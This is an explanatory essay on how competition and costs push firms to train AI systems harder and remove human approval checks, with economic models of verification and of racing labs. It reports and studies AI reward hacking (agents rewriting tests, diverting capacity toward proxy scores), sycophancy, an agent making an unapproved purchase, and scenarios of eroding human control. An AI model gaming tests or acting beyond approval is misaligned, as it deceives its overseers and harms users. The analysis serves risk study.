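# Competitive and economic incentives to raise the optimization strength and autonomy of AI systems

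## What it means to optimize harder and supervise less

An AI coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer. Many agents ask a programmer for approval before each command, and a software company that uses one has to decide whether to keep those prompts. If the agent issues 200 commands in an afternoon and each approval takes ten seconds, the prompts take up about 33 minutes of a programmer's time and interrupt their other work. Switching them off makes the work go faster, but then nobody checks commands before they run, including any that would delete the wrong folder.

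The company that trained the model made a different choice earlier. It could keep pushing the model toward a measurable target, such as the share of programming tests its code passes, or stop sooner and accept a lower score. Economists and AI safety researchers disagree about how competition affects these two choices. Some expect rivalry, wage costs and the value of speed to lead firms toward harder training and fewer checks. Others expect lawsuits, lost customers and the unreliability of the systems to hold firms back.

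### Proxies and how they fail

Nobody can score "good software" directly during training, so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the firm or its customers want. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for learning. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), gives other examples in *What failure looks like* (2019), including reported crimes as a proxy for crime and reported life satisfaction as a proxy for a good life.

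*An Economy of AI Agents* compares the reward that a designer specifies for an AI system to an employment contract. Neither covers every circumstance, so "even though AI agents are optimizers, we cannot be sure what they are optimizing" (Hadfield and Koh, 2025).

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it strongly. For example, a call center learns something about its staff by recording call lengths, but if it starts paying bonuses for short calls, the staff hang up on difficult customers.

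Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend. A coding agent told to make the tests pass can rewrite the tests. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Donald Hobson imagines a system told to reduce crime that makes the crime report forms longer, so fewer people finish them and reported crime falls.

Optimization strength is how far training or search moves a system toward whatever scores highest on its proxy. The stronger the optimization, the more likely the system is to score well without achieving the intended goal. Christiano argues that machine learning makes proxies riskier because it can try so many strategies. If a search covers a dozen ways to lower reported crime, the highest-scoring one may well reduce actual crime, but if it covers a million, the highest-scoring one is more likely to involve tampering with the reports, because changing reports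 is easier than changing criminals' behavior.

Regularization, which is any term or limit in training that keeps a system near a starting point even if that lowers its score, works against this. A restaurant owner who asks the cook for better customer ratings but allows only small changes to the house recipes gives up some ratings, but also prevents the cook from raising them by adding more and more sugar. For language models, a common regularizer is the KL penalty, which lowers the training score as the model diverges from a reference model. A developer who reduces this penalty lets the model move further toward the proxy.

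### Two settings, often in different hands

Autonomy is the range of actions a system may take, and how long it may run, without a person's approval. An employee who can spend $5,000 on the company card without asking has more autonomy than one who can spend $50. A human check is a point at which a person must approve an action, or can stop it, before it takes effect, such as the second signature required on a large company payment.

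*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes what happens when such a point is missing. A user asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. An approval step before any purchase would have caught the mistake.

Optimization strength and autonomy can each increase without the other. A chess program searches very hard for the winning move but can only move chess pieces. A chatbot trained hard on user ratings can still only produce text, and its most likely failure is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A software company that turns off approval prompts increases its model's autonomy without changing the model's weights. A twenty-line script that pays invoices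 overnight has a fair amount of autonomy but does no optimization.

Different firms often control the two settings. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, the system deployer who builds a product on the model, and the user. The developer mostly determines optimization strength, while the deployer and the user decide most of what the system may do unsupervised. The software company deciding about its prompts therefore may not know how hard the developer trained the model to pass tests, or how much regularization it used. The settings also influence each other. If harder training makes an agent more reliable, its users have more reason to stop checking it.

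People worry about combining strong optimization with wide freedom to act. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a skeptical reply to Christiano, summarizes the fear that powerful systems will optimize easy-to-measure goals "well past the point when they correlated with what we actually want." A strong optimizer with little freedom can only propose using a loophole, and a person can reject the proposal. A weak optimizer with wide freedom makes clumsy mistakes but does not search for loopholes. A strong optimizer with wide freedom can find a loophole and use it before anyone checks.

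As a rule of thumb, the worst proxy failures need both strong optimization and light supervision, though either can do harm alone. A simple script with access to a bank account can do plenty of damage, and the harm from flattering answers adds up over millions of users. But if the worst failures need both, the size of the risk depends partly on whether firms have reason to optimize harder and supervise less.

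### What pulls firms each way

Market share is the most familiar reason to optimize harder and supervise less. A developer whose model scores higher on tests sells more of it, whether or not customers' software gets better. On the deployment side, Shavit and colleagues describe a hypothetical market in which coding agents write features quickly but occasionally introduce a serious security flaw. One company suspects that its competitor runs these agents unsupervised and feels pressure to do the same. Eventually every firm's code is open to attack, "even if each individual firm would've preferred to go slower."

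Supervising less also saves labor. Someone has to check whether the system's output is right, and the wages and delay involved make up the firm's verification cost. Reviewing code takes a skilled programmer, whose time the agent was meant to save. A second AI model can do some of the reviewing, but Shavit and colleagues point out that running the same model again as a monitor may double the computing bill. Competing deployers then have a reason to cut monitoring so they can undercut each other on price. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding an AI system when more human labor goes into each deployment. A firm that automates to save labor reduces the labor available for this.

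Human approval slows a system down, in addition to adding wage costs. A system that needs a second for each step may wait a minute for a person to approve it. Firms can also pay for approval that doesn't work as a check. A user who must approve many actions has to approve each one quickly, and Shavit and colleagues worry that the approval becomes a "rubber stamp."

Liability is an opposing incentive. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. They acknowledge that this can fail. In the cheesecake example, the developer, the deployer, the user and even the airline could each have stopped the purchase, and each can blame the others.

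The effect of reputation is less clear. Semafor attributes the slow commercial rollout of Google's driverless cars to the company's understanding of the reputational risk. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by contrast, predicts that without enough regulation and clear standards, the car companies "will cut corners" to reach the market quickly. Both are journalistic judgments, and they could both be right about different companies.

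The need for reliability is probably the most dependable restraint, because it applies even without lawsuits or bad press. Agents often carry out long chains of actions, and small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Few businesses can sell such an agent without somebody checking its work.

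Customers also dislike gamed results. A buyer who discovers that the agent passed the tests by rewriting them will look for another supplier, but the buyer has to discover it first. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, lists both being useful to the user and only appearing useful among the traits that could help AI products spread.

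All four restraints work through costs that the firm itself bears. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and a firm that counts only its own costs will check too little to prevent such harm, even if it judges the risk perfectly.

### Two expectations about human control

Christiano and Hendrycks both expect competition to erode human control, by somewhat different routes. Christiano starts with profit, which is a proxy for value to consumers. As machine learning makes corporations better at pursuing profit, he expects more of it to come from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. People notice the early problems and fix them with better proxies and ad hoc rules. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people delegate them to systems that also learn by trial and error to pursue something measurable. In his words, "human control over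 levers of power gradually becomes less and less effective." Some states may try to slow this process, but he thinks they "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily."

The essay describes what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means getting a system to try to do what its operators want. He does not present this as the most likely future. In the comments, he says that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

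Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies wherever variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions, since firms adapt them to different jobs, build new ones out of old ones and imitate whatever sells. In a story he labels hypothetical, people check the outputs carefully at first, but after months or years with nothing to correct, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency." People then give the systems vaguer goals, and later access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Selection also acts on the rules that firms give their agents. Hendrycks expects an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to do better than one that must never break it, because it has more options. In his account, companies that resist the trend lose to those that follow it.

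*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the same "strong pressures to replace humans with AIs" and "cede more control to them." Its section on evolution draws heavily on Hendrycks's essay, so it hardly counts as separate support.

A sensible manager could go wrong by reducing checks on an agent because its record is clean. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 1,000 jobs. It has about a 74% chance of completing 300 jobs in a row without a disaster, so a manager who removes the check after those 300 jobs has learned very little about the risk of one. Shavit and colleagues also expect agents to succeed on average but fail in rare, important cases, which firms under pressure can miss or ignore.

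Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, and write, "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact." They argue that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting organizations to adopt the product take different amounts of time, and that in safety-critical work adoption trails technical capability by decades. In their view, institutions and regulators limit the speed of adoption, and firms have their own reason to keep control, because poorly controlled systems are bad for business.

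Both sides expect the coding agent's approval prompts to disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor regard human approval of every action as an extreme form of oversight. They think that in most settings it either destroys much of the benefit of automation and ends in rubber-stamping, or is "outcompeted by a less safe solution." That view is consistent with Hendrycks's position. But Narayanan and Kapoor see many other ways to stay in control, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The two sides disagree about whether firms will pay for good enough substitutes, so a simple count of approval prompts is poor evidence for either.

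Both positions have critics. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Hobson replies that people would quickly spot the longer crime forms and patch the system, and would do so many times before it found a trick they could not see. Carl Shulman, also commenting, doubts that the slow decline could last. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo manipulation such as click-maximizing on social media, and that people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly everything else. Hobson's reply is persuasive for failures that leave visible traces, but less so for Christiano's later stages, which begin when people can no longer tell what went wrong.

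Narayanan and Kapoor responded to their critics in September 2025 with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which again emphasizes deployment rather than raw capability. They say they find so little middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how technology changes society.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes the inference that AI is a normal technology because its impacts are gradual. It concedes that impacts "may indeed arrive gradually," but only at first, and argues that a slow start does not show that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. This objection seriously weakens the argument from pace but leaves the business argument mostly intact. However fast the technology moves, a firm loses money on an unreliable system, provided that the failures show up in time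 and the firm pays for them.

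## Economic models of one firm's choice to keep a human check

A firm that counts only its own costs will keep a human check if the check costs less than the losses it prevents. Let c be the cost of one check, p the chance that an action is harmful, d the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, L the size of the loss from a harmful action, and s the share of that loss that the firm bears. The check pays when

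c < p × d × L × s

Suppose an AI agent at a payment company transfers customers' money, and a harmful action is a transfer to the wrong account. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour spends two minutes checking each transfer, so c is $2. One transfer in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each one the reviewer misses causes a $10,000 loss. If the company bears the whole loss, each check saves it an expected 0.001 × 0.8 × $10,000 × 1 = $8. The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the decision depends on. The reviewer catches 80% of wrong transfers in every row below.

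| Situation | p | L | s | Expected loss to the company that a check prevents | Does a $2 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 1 | $8.00 | Yes |
| Customers bear nine-tenths of the loss | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 0.1 | $0.80 | No |
| The agent errs a tenth as often | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | 1 | $0.80 | No |
| The agent errs a tenth as often, but an error costs $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 | $80.00 | Yes |

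The company drops the check when customers bear most of the loss or when the agent rarely errs. If the agent errs once in 10,000 transfers, a $2 check prevents only $0.80 of total harm, so dropping it is sensible. If customers bear nine-tenths of the loss, the check still prevents $8 of harm, but dropping it leaves the company $1.20 better off per transfer and its customers $7.20 worse off. Someone who knows only that the company let its reviewers go can't tell which of these happened.

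With the original numbers, the check saves the company money only if the company bears more than a quarter of the loss. How much a real firm bears depends on the law, its insurance and whether it has the assets to pay. The million-dollar case matters because firms tend to give more valuable work to agents that have become more reliable, so L can rise while p falls.

Wages are only part of c. If transfers wait an hour for a reviewer, some customers will move to a faster company. If this costs $7 per transfer in lost business, the check now costs $9 and prevents $8 of loss. It no longer pays for itself, even though the company bears the whole loss and the reviewer is as good as before. Blocking legitimate transfers by mistake also adds to c.

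The company could also review only the transfers large enough to justify the cost of a check. If a wrong transfer loses the full amount, the original $2 check breaks even on a transfer of $2,500, so the company would review only transfers above that.

Harder training also changes the calculation, sometimes for the worse. It may reduce ordinary mistakes, which lowers p. But reward hacking can lower d, because reviewers often rely on the same tests and signals that the developer trained the model to satisfy. Suppose harder training halves both, so that one transfer in 2,000 is wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones. Despite fewer mistakes, the expected harm that gets past the reviewer rises from $2 to $3 per transfer. The check now prevents only $2 of loss per transfer, which is what it costs. The company therefore has no reason to keep it, and dropping it raises the expected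 harm to $5.

All of this assumes that the company knows p and d. A short clean record is weak evidence about p, as in the earlier example of 300 clean jobs. The company can work out d only if it later learns which mistakes its reviewer missed, although field studies have measured catch rates for some kinds of supervision.

### Tasks that are cheap to automate and expensive to verify

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar comparison for every task in an economy. They argue that AI lowers the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, so people's capacity to check work becomes the main limit on growth.

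One model ranks tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest). Having AI do task i costs i/K, where K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. A firm automates a task when this cost is below the wage w. If w is 1 and K is 0.4, firms automate the easiest 40% of tasks. Doubling K raises this to 80%, and once K reaches 1, firms automate everything.

Verifying a task costs w × t/S, where t is the time until the outcome is known and S is the reviewer's experience (unrelated to the share s above). That time might be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experienced reviewers can often judge work without waiting for the outcome, so a higher S lowers the cost. A long wait is expensive even if reading the work takes only minutes, because the reviewer remains responsible for the result the whole time.

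Firms verify a task only if this cost is below their verification budget, B. At a wage of $100 an hour and an S of 10, verification costs $10 for work whose errors show up after one hour and $10,000 for work whose errors show up after 1,000 hours. A firm with a budget of $500 verifies only the first kind. If AI can do both kinds cheaply, the first is in what Catalini and colleagues call the safe industrial zone. The second is in the runaway risk zone, where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Tasks that AI cannot yet do cheaply fall into two other zones, depending on whether firms can afford to verify them.

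As K grows, more tasks enter the runaway risk zone, and S does not keep up. S may even shrink, because junior staff gain experience by doing the routine work that firms automate first. In the model, the long-run level of experience equals the amount of practice people get, on the job or in simulations, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If automation halves the practice, S eventually halves and every task costs twice as much to verify.

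That doubling assumes reviewers' wages stay the same. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let expert wages rise faster than expertise, so that firms can't afford the best reviewers. With that assumption, however, their formula makes verification cheaper when experience falls. This is the opposite of the core model's result, and they don't reconcile the two.

A bigger weakness is that Catalini and colleagues assume the verification budget, B, rather than deriving it from what firms want, so some tasks are too expensive to verify because of the budget they chose. They also treat a task as deployed whenever it is cheap to automate, whether or not anyone can verify it. They therefore partly assume the unverified deployment they warn about.

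They sketch how a firm might choose its verification budget, B, by raising it until another dollar of verification prevents only a dollar of the losses the firm would have to pay for. This is close to the condition for keeping a check, with misalignment in place of p and the firm's legal and reputational exposure in place of L × s. The chosen budget rises with that exposure and with the number of agents in use, and it falls as the agents become better aligned. Firms with almost no exposure spend as little on verification as they can.

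A firm that finds checking too expensive can keep a person doing the job instead of running an agent unchecked. Suppose the payment company saves $6 per transfer by replacing an employee who never sends money to the wrong account with the agent. Once delay has raised the cost of a check to $9, the company loses $5 per transfer on a checked agent. An unchecked agent saves $6 but causes $10 of expected loss, so the company would lose $4 per transfer and goes back to the employee. If customers bear nine-tenths of that expected loss, though, the unchecked agent costs the company only $1 and leaves it $5 ahead. High verification costs therefore lead to unsupervised agents only if the losses the firm itself bears are smaller than what it saves by automating.

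Catalini and colleagues point out two effects of checking that the simple condition leaves out. Reviewers' corrections are good training data, so a firm may keep checks longer than the prevented losses alone would justify, until the agent has learned enough to make the reviewers unnecessary. Checking also produces tools and safety knowledge that other firms can use. The firm that pays for the checks captures little of this benefit, so it will tend to check too little even if it bears every loss its own agents cause.

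A firm could also use AI to check AI. In the formula that Catalini and colleagues use, the cost of an AI check falls toward zero as computing power grows, so in theory almost every task becomes affordable to verify. However, they warn that a checker with the same architecture as the agent is likely to miss the same errors.

Suppose the payment company can use an AI checker that costs five cents per transfer, compared with $2 for the reviewer, and that catches 80% of the wrong transfers in a test. If it catches only 10% of the mistakes that the agent makes in real use, it prevents $1 of expected loss instead of $8. Every transfer is checked, but the remaining expected loss is $9 instead of the $2 implied by the test. Catalini and colleagues assume that errors shared by the agent and the checker are a large problem, but they don't estimate how large. A checker that fails in different ways from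 the agent would do much better.

### People stop paying attention when the AI decides

The models so far assume that the reviewer catches a fixed share of mistakes. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) instead let people choose how hard to work. They find that a firm may keep a person in charge of decisions because people put in less effort when the AI has the final say. They call this falling "asleep at the wheel."

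In their model, a firm must choose among projects whose payoffs nobody knows at first. An employee can try to learn the payoffs, and more effort raises the chance of success. The AI learns them with a fixed probability and no effort. The AI picks the project that is best for the firm, while the employee prefers one that is worth slightly less to the firm. The firm decides in advance whether the employee or the AI has authority. The one without authority reports what it has found, and the firm does nothing if neither knows the payoffs.

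When the AI has authority, the employee's effort matters only if the AI has found nothing. When the employee has authority, effort also lets them choose their favorite project over the AI's, so they have more reason to work. In both cases, they work less hard as the AI gets better.

This can favor letting the employee decide, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best project is worth $100 to the firm, the employee's favorite is worth $90, and the AI finds the best project 60% of the time. The employee gets half as much from the firm's best project as from their own favorite. With the simple effort cost that Athey, Bryan and Gans use in their examples, the employee learns the payoffs 40% of the time if the AI decides and 70% of the time if the employee decides. The firm's expected payoff is then $74.40 if the AI decides and $81 if the employee does. If the employee's favorite is worth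 only $70 to the firm, the AI should decide, because the employee's extra effort goes into finding projects that are worth much less to the firm.

In the same model, a firm can have reason to prefer a weaker AI. With the $90 project and no AI, the employee learns the payoffs every time and the firm earns $90, more than it gets from either arrangement with the AI. Athey and colleagues also describe a case in which the firm deliberately uses an AI that favors projects the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid its recommendation. The problem disappears if the AI is perfect, because the firm gives it authority and no longer needs the employee's effort.

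This restrains autonomy, but probably only to a limited extent. The firm in the model pays nothing for the employee's time and loses nothing by waiting, so the model leaves out the labor savings and speed that make firms want to remove people. The employee in the model also looks for good projects, which is more interesting work than approving hundreds of transfers.

Other models examine the reviewer's incentives at the approval step. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person can accept the AI's answer or put in the effort to solve the problem alone. They accept unless their own accuracy exceeds the AI's by enough to justify the effort. Suppose a reviewer would be right 95% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer would give up ten percentage points of accuracy to avoid the effort. The reviewer then rationally accepts the AI's answer, which doubles the error rate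 from 5% to 10%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a similar gap between worker and firm. The firm wants at least as much human effort per project as the worker chooses to give, and it still values some effort at points where the worker would have stopped.

These results suggest that a firm can pay for a human check without getting a careful review. In the condition for keeping a check, d depends on what the reviewer gains from catching a mistake, while L × s is what the firm loses if nobody catches it. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organizations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job. A firm could pay reviewers a bonus for each harmful action they catch, but the bonus adds to c. If careful reviews cost too much, the firm may decide that a careless one isn't worth even $2.

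### Wages and prices as a substitute for checks

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies agents that their owners cannot fully control, and asks whether ordinary market forces would restrain them anyway. In the main model of Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorized task that raises a proxy score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. The owner cares only about profit. The agent maximizes

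m × (profit from useful work) + (proxy score from diverted capacity)

where m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. Each additional unit of diverted capacity adds less to the proxy score than the one before. The agent therefore diverts capacity up to the point where another unit would add no more to the score than it takes away from expected profit.

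Falling wages limit how much capacity agents divert. When agents across the economy divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labor, so they want fewer workers. The number of people looking for work stays the same, so wages fall. Cheaper labor makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, and because each agent puts some weight on profit, it diverts less than it would have at the old wage.

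Useful work becomes more valuable as it becomes scarce, which acts as a restraint even when wages don't change, and falling wages add to it. With the production values that Pinter uses for illustration, if an agent at a single firm halves its useful work and wages stay the same, the value of one more unit of that work rises by about 59%. If every agent does the same and wages fall, the value rises by about 74%.

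The prices of goods can have a similar effect. Pinter also considers an economy that combines software with consumer devices. If device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which gives agents at software firms more reason to write working software instead of aiming for high test scores.

All of this depends on the agent caring about profit. Pinter suggests that it might care because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing budget. An agent that valued only its proxy score would ignore wages and prices.

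Shared risk weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes that more diversion anywhere in the economy raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output, and cites the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face as an example of how an agent can harm other firms. A disaster reduces profit but does not change the proxy score, because the agent gets credit for passing a test today even if the firm loses its income tomorrow. For example, if a disaster would destroy half of output and its probability rises from zero to 20%, m falls from 1 to 0.9. The agent then gives profit 10% less weight while the weight on its score stays the same, so it diverts more, which raises the risk further.

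This feedback can give the same economy more than one stable outcome. In one illustration, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, agents may divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect other agents to do. Agents who expect little diversion divert little because useful work looks rewarding, while those who expect a lot see less point in earning profits that a disaster will probably wipe out. There is also an equilibrium at about 35%, but small errors in expectations push the economy away from it.

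No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because each is too small to change the overall risk and so treats the probability of disaster as given. In the terms used earlier, a firm's s is close to zero for the shared part of the harm, even if it checks its own agents well for mistakes that it pays for itself. In the one-sector version of the model, firms also install too much AI capacity. In Pinter's numerical example, they install 1 unit, while 0.86 would be best for human welfare. With two sectors, firms can instead install too little, because more capacity in one sector may reduce diversion in the other.

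Pinter then lets owners pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to their agents. A single firm that verifies more gets more useful work from its agent without noticeably affecting wages. When every firm verifies more, they all get more useful AI work and want more labor, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so the agents resume diverting some capacity. This offsets only part of the gain from verification, but verification also costs money, so welfare need not rise. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare, because it reduces diversion and shared risk without sacrificing useful production.

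This offset is a reason to be careful about adding up the benefits of checks firm by firm, but it is a fairly weak argument against checking. It works through wages in an economy with a fixed supply of labor, and a reviewer who stops a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account still saves the money.

Nobody has measured these effects in real firms, so their sizes are unknown. To get a rough idea, Pinter asked language models to guess plausible values for a simplified economy. Pinter collected 12 sets of answers labeled as coming from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, but could not verify the exact versions. With the central values from these answers, agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and the probability of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The low diversion mostly reflects the language models' own inputs, because Pinter had asked them how much agents would divert if there were no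 shared risk. The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which gave disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

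## Economic models of rivalry between firms

Competition gives a firm a reason to finish first. Suppose two payment companies are each building a system for instant transfers, and the first to finish will win a $10 million contract. Each has a 50% chance. If one company skips a round of safety tests, its chance rises to 60%, which is worth $1 million, but it also takes on $600,000 in expected losses from errors, so it skips the tests. If its rival does the same, both chances return to 50%, and each company is $600,000 worse off than if both had tested.

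A disaster at one company can also harm its rival. If it led regulators to ban instant transfers, both companies would lose their business, but a company deciding whether to test counts only its own part of that loss.

### Skipping precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

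Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e stands for enmity. A disaster leaves every team with 0. A team therefore considers losing as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and doesn't care who wins when e is 0.

The model's prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of

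s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning, and the gain is larger when capability varies little between teams. The cut does harm only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, so it takes fewer.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

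| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Larger differences in capability make the race safer, because a team then gains little by skimping on precautions. With two teams, full enmity and no information, the risk disappears once μ reaches 2.

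Much of this follows because the model subtracts safety from capability. Every precaution lowers a team's score, and no customer prefers the safer product. If careful testing also made a system reliable enough to sell, some safety would add to a team's score, and a team could win by testing more. The teams also choose their precautions only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. Experiments could test whether people would play such a game as the equilibrium predicts.

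### How much faster competing laboratories go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, models how fast labs develop AI rather than how many precautions they take. Three labs divide their compute (chips, data centers and electricity) among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Each lab chooses one share for capability research and keeps it for the whole period. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest, so a lab that uses half its compute for capability research has 45% left for customers.

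The labs go through a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and makes all later models less dangerous, which is a reason to go slowly. But a slower lab also spends more months running models that are already dangerous. With Gan's baseline numbers, the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

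Labs have reason to hurry because they prefer to be paid sooner and because arriving early improves their odds of winning a commercial prize worth half of the total value at stake. A lab that arrives a year before two equally fast rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own third of the loss.

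Gan calculates how much a month of delay must lower the hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, before a lab will accept it. A lab gains 0.25% by arriving a month earlier because it discounts the future, and another 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. Because the lab counts only a third of the losses, the delay must lower the hazard by three times the total gain of 2.75%, or about 0.083. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, their odds don't change and all the losses are counted. The labs then accept a month of delay that lowers the hazard by only 0.0025.

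| Situation | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Each lab counts all the losses its own research causes, but the prize remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects the prize, but each lab counts only its own losses | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
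| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Such tiny research shares can still complete the takeoff in a few years because compute doubles every six months. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months. The common rule in the table maximizes the labs' joint profits and leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

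The race raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points over the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of this gap if it is the first change made, but only 39% if the labs already count all the losses from their own research. The order matters because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the losses gives three times as much weight to any gain from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

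This split depends on how dangerous full speed is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap shrinks to 21 percentage points. Removing the contest then closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%, so the losses that each lab ignores explain more of the gap than the contest does.

Gan's model is useful for estimating what follows from racing at an assumed speed, but it doesn't show that real labs face a contest strong enough to make them race that fast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and then chose the contest strength that would make labs pick that share. A contest half as strong would lead them to spend 8% on research and take 29 months, with a 49% chance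 of catastrophe. A contest twice as strong would raise the share to 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength makes spending half of compute on research an equilibrium.

Gan's model also leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' goals. If every lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the racing labs put the other 75% into research and leave nothing for customers. A real company with subscribers to keep would be unlikely to do this. Under this safety requirement, the model's chance of catastrophe is 53.6% if the labs race and 4.1% under a common rule.

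In this model, a single lab achieves little by holding back. If one lab adopts the common rule's tiny research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Gan also concludes that safety audits without a speed limit, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, leave labs with the same reason to hurry. Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow labs to the common rule's pace, because none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real releases come with delays and leave some research private.

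### When rivals can pace themselves

In Gan's model, labs choose their research share once, so none can slow down on condition that the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, and can observe each other. Safety advances at a constant speed, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safety level. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

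A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which the firms advance together at the speed of safety. The outcome depends on h, a single disaster rate that summarizes the risk of racing forever:

| Disaster rate | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
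| h between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| h above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower limit comes from comparing racing together with pacing together. Racing adds 1 − g to both firms' speed, and each unit of shared progress raises profit at rate α − β. If the disaster rate is lower than this gain, racing is more profitable, and either firm would abandon an agreement to pace. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival never slows down. Slowing alone costs the firm α per unit, because it gives up its own progress while the rival continues, so slowing is worthwhile only at a higher risk.

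In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of top speed, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm with a small lead loses about 1.5% of its value if it slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing. Both firms race if each expects the other to race, and both pace if each expects the other to pace but to race after any violation. Faster safety progress and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain.

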